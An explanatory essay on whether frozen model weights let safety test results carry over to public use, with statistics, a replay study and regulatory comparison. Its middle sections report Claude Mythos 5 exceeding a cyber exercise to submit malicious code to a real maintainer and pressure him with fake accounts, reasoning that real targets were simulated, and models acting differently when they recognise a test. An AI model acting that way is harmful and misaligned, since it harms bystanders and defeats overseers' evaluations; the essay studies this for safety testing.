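1. The same weights and settings give the same distribution of replies to the same context.
2. A test takes a sample from that distribution.
3. The results therefore still hold when the public sends the same contexts as the testers.
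4. The results therefore hold in public use.

Earlier tests support conclusions about a model's behavior in public use only if the public sends it messages much like the testers', and freezing the weights does nothing to ensure that.

The formula for the harm rate shows how similar the inputs have to be. Suppose no input is more than r times as common in use as in the test. Then

$$H_{\text{use}}=\sum_x D_{\text{use}}(x)\,h(x;\theta)\;\le\; r\sum_x D_{\text{test}}(x)\,h(x;\theta)=r\,H_{\text{test}}$$

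If the failure rate on the test inputs is 0.1% and no input is more than 10 times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most 1%. But if people send something that the testers had no chance of sending, no such multiple exists, and the test puts no limit on the failure rate in use.

### The case for freezing

If the weights keep changing, the argument for trusting earlier tests fails, because the same context may get a different distribution of replies tomorrow. This is the main objection that Miller and colleagues raise to software that learns from the public. They argue that its developers cannot be confident how it will behave, so they should expect surprises, and that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". Microsoft may not have foreseen the particular attack on Tay, but in their view it should have known that Tay might do something it had not predicted.

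They would allow learning software, but they ask its developers to control what it first learns from, submit to something like a university's ethics board, disclose what is unknown about the system, and test and filter it more than ordinary software. In 2011 they had gone further, writing that they preferred software agents to be "boringly predictable". A frozen language model doesn't fully meet that standard because it draws its replies at random, but the probability of each reply to a given prompt stays the same.

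Fixed odds allow testers to add their results together. Suppose 3,000 independent trials produce no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time:

$$(1-0.001)^{3000}\approx 0.05$$

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. If an outside institute runs another 3,000 trials on the same weights and also finds no failures, the combined limit falls to about 0.05%. If the developer had updated the weights in between, the two sets of trials would be tests of different models, so nobody could simply combine the results.

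A frozen model also helps after something goes wrong. Engineers can reproduce a bad reply from the saved context, add a filter and check that the filter stops it. Investigators can rerun an incident, changing one detail at a time.

### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

The UK AI Security Institute published an investigation of this kind in October 2026. In July it had been testing whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on general releases such as Fable 5. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's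 software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

During the attack, Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They began with a summary of the model's work up to the moment before it submitted the malicious code. The history of a long task outgrows a model's context, so the software running the task periodically replaces it with such a summary. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications, which indicated in various ways that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued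 from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. The researchers ran 25 trials at each of nine levels of clarification.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 trials with 16 clarifications, so the true rate in this situation is above about 89%, with 95% confidence. After the researchers added a section to the summary with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

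They also used the edited summaries to ask Mythos 5 directly about the attack. Once the summary contained about four clarifications, the model usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it resumed the task instead, it attacked just as often as before.

The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" because the clearly invalid arguments they found all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the maintainer's project contained a file called CLAUDE.md, which programmers use to give instructions to an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 often took this file as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. The researchers suspect that training had rewarded reasoning that let the model finish its task, but they had no access to the training records that could confirm this.

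Anthropic's promise never to change the weights behind a model name mattered here because, if Mythos 5 had kept learning after July, the researchers could not have known whether a difference in its behaviour came from their edits or from its new weights. But the replay differed from the incident, since they had edited the summary and simulated the results of the model's commands. It is good evidence of how Mythos 5 behaves in very similar situations, but weaker evidence of why it acted as it did that day.

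### What a clean test leaves out

The 0.1% limit from 3,000 clean trials applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as those in the test. Even on those inputs, a service that sends a billion replies a day could stay under the limit and still fail almost a million times a day. Testers would need about three billion clean trials to show with the same confidence that the failure rate was below one in a billion.

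The trials must also be independent. If the testers write 30 prompts and send each one 100 times, they get 3,000 replies but have tried only 30 prompts. Even if every reply is acceptable, nearly 10% of the prompts people might write could still fail every time.

A clean test gives almost no information about a rare prompt that an attacker will look for. Suppose one prompt in a million is a jailbreak that works half the time. A random test of 3,000 prompts has only a 0.3% chance of including one, so it will probably come out clean, and the testers will correctly conclude that the average failure rate is below 0.1%. But an attacker who has found a jailbreak can send it every time and get a failure rate of 50%, which is 500 times the testers' limit.

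Testers can instead search for jailbreaks as attackers do. But if experts try 3,000 times and fail to break the model, the result shows only that those people found nothing in a search of that length. It is no longer an estimate of how often the model will fail in public.

Fixed software can also surprise its developers, who may not know how it will respond to inputs nobody has tested. Miller and colleagues mention an accident in which a driver died after Tesla's autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry from the sky. They point out that the autopilot was not learning software, and use the accident to argue for stricter oversight of experiments on public roads. The accident also weakens the contrast they draw elsewhere between software that learns and software that doesn't.

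The Mythos 5 replay shows how easily testers can choose the wrong inputs. Asking a model whether an attack would be harmful creates a different context from giving it a task that an attack would help it complete. Six of the seven models in Järviniemi and colleagues' main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. They would have scored well on a safety test made up of such questions. Freezing the weights would have kept those scores accurate for the questions, but the scores would still have been a poor guide to what the models did during a task. The size of the gap between the models' answers and actions depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

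### Forecasting failures that are too rare to test

Testers can get more information from a small test by measuring how likely each prompt is to cause a failure. A prompt that causes one failure in 10,000 attempts will probably look safe if the tester tries it once. But a tester who can measure that probability can better predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger collection will be. Jones and colleagues based a forecasting method on this idea.

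Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. In a collection of 1,000 prompts, for instance, the worst one should have a failure probability of roughly Q(1,000). The researchers found that for large n, Q approximately follows the rule

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

They estimate the constants C and k from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. Under this rule, each tenfold increase in n divides −ln Q by the same number. In the hypothetical example below, that number is 1.5:

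| Number of prompts, n | −ln Q(n) | Failure probability of the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% | Forecast |

A developer whose tests found no prompt with a failure probability above 1% should therefore expect one prompt in 100,000 to be much more dangerous. The rule comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a collection, such as the worst flood in a century.

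Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. To save computing time, the researchers mostly measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which they could calculate without generating many replies.

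When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, it was that close 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 2% could mean anything from 0.2% to 20%. But overestimates err on the side of caution, and the method underestimated only 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of concentrating on the worst, underestimated 72% of the time.

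In a smaller experiment, where Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote complete replies, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts. In another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under varying instructions from a hypothetical developer. The forecasts of its worst answers were off by 5 percentage points on average. Choosing an answer from a list is much easier to measure than what an agent would do with real tools, so this is only modest evidence that the method can predict misbehaviour by agents.

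The method makes a test more useful for larger numbers of similar prompts, but it doesn't cover new kinds of prompt. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the source of the prompts, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies. Testing 3,000 ordinary prompts might give no hint of the rare jailbreak in the example.

They suggest that developers could also make forecasts from live traffic. The highest failure probability seen so far would then serve as a warning, and the sample would change as users changed. This would help with gradual shifts, though someone could still use a completely new jailbreak. If the developer changed the weights, they would have to measure the failure probabilities again.

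### When a model recognises the test

A frozen model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use if something in the context suggests that it is being tested. Its output probabilities for any given context stay the same, but the contexts in such tests contain a clue that ordinary use lacks.

Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none of its 300 runs. If those 300 runs were independent, Opus 5.5's true rate would be below about 1%, but each scenario was run three times, so they may not have been independent. Newer Anthropic models also raised the possibility that they were in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended, much more often than Mythos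 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had thought somebody could get hurt. But Mythos 5 attacked a real person in July while describing that person as simulated, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation is a poor reason to ignore what it does there.

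Testers can reduce the problem by making their tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test setup that models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment.

### Attackers also get a fixed target

Attackers can accumulate results just as testers can, because a jailbreak for a frozen model keeps working until the developer changes something other than the weights. Frequent weight updates would break some jailbreaks, but others would still work, and testers would have to start again after each update.

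Defenders of frozen weights reply that developers can change the safeguards around the model instead. Anthropic already treats these safeguards as a separate layer. According to iTnews, its invitation-only model, Mythos 5, lacks the safety classifiers included in Fable 5, a related model that is generally available.

Suppose testers have measured a model without any filter, and the developer then adds one that stops a share b(x) of the harmful replies to input x. The product's failure rate on that input becomes

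$$h_{\text{product}}(x)=[1-b(x)]\,h(x;\theta)\le h(x;\theta)$$

A filter that only blocks replies cannot make the product more harmful than the model was in the original test, as long as the inputs are the same. The developer can therefore update the filter every week without losing the model's safety results, but has to check that the product is still useful.

This guarantee fails if the filter does more than block. Fable 5's new classifier passes blocked requests to an older model, which has its own failure rate. An agent may also respond to a blocked command by trying another route, which creates contexts that nobody has tested.

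Miller and colleagues praise a social network called Candid for a similar division of labour. Its learning software scored users' posts and withheld those that scored badly, but wrote nothing for the public itself, so a mistake mostly affected one person. A chatbot's developer could likewise combine a frozen model with a filter that keeps learning. Attackers might poison the filter, but if it can only block, it can't let through anything worse than the model would have produced without it. They could also teach it to block harmless messages, which would annoy users but be much less dangerous.

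Changing safeguards works well against attacks the developer knows about. It only partly protects against unknown ones, because the developer has tested the filter, like the model, on a limited set of inputs. Getting past both the filter and the model usually takes more work. But attackers don't face the filter when it is absent, as it was in the July test, or when they have their own copy of the weights.

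### Where regulators draw the line

Medical regulators faced this problem before chatbots became popular. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, distinguishes "locked" algorithms from "adaptive" ones. A locked algorithm gives the same result whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process.

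Taken literally, this definition excludes most chatbots with frozen weights, because they draw their replies at random. The natural equivalent for a chatbot is that the same input always gives the same probability for each possible reply.

The FDA's paper divides adaptation into learning, when the algorithm works out how to change, and updating, when the new version goes into use. Periodic retraining leaves time for tests between the two, while online learning leaves almost none. At the time, the FDA had typically authorised only locked algorithms, and a manufacturer that retrained one on new data would often have needed a new review. The agency worried that this would prevent devices from improving with experience, so it proposed to review some changes in advance.

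The 2019 paper's proposal has since become official guidance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a manufacturer's plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that other modifications may still require a new application.

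JD Supra's *FDA Releases Long-Anticipated Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Devices*, which discusses the December 2024 version of the guidance, explains that these plans can cover updates that software makes automatically as well as those that need human approval. The FDA therefore doesn't require frozen weights, but it wants manufacturers to decide in advance how a device may change and how they will check each change. Cursor similarly tests every new Composer checkpoint, although it sets its own standards.

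The European Union's AI Act takes much the same approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling such a system, a provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

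For high-risk systems that keep learning, Article 15 adds a requirement that developers eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. For example, a system that learned from its own prejudiced decisions could become steadily more prejudiced. The article also requires appropriate protection against data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model fail, so a developer cannot comply just by freezing the weights.

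| | FDA, medical devices | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system keep learning after release? | Yes, within a plan that the FDA has reviewed | Yes |
| What happens when a planned change takes effect? | No new application | No new conformity assessment |
| What about a major change outside the plan? | It may need a new application | It needs a new conformity assessment |

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products that already need outside safety checks, including many medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may not hold. The high-risk rules usually don't cover ordinary chatbots.

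Medical regulation also limits what a device is for, which helps keep its inputs close to those in its tests. In the 2019 paper, the FDA counts it as a modification when a manufacturer adapts software to another company's scanners or extends a product for adults to children. It also notes that, for both locked and adaptive algorithms, the rigour of an evaluation depends partly on whether the test data suits the purpose. A locked program that checks mammograms for breast cancer will mostly receive mammograms, whereas people can send a general-purpose chatbot anything, including prompts that somebody has spent weeks designing to make it fail.
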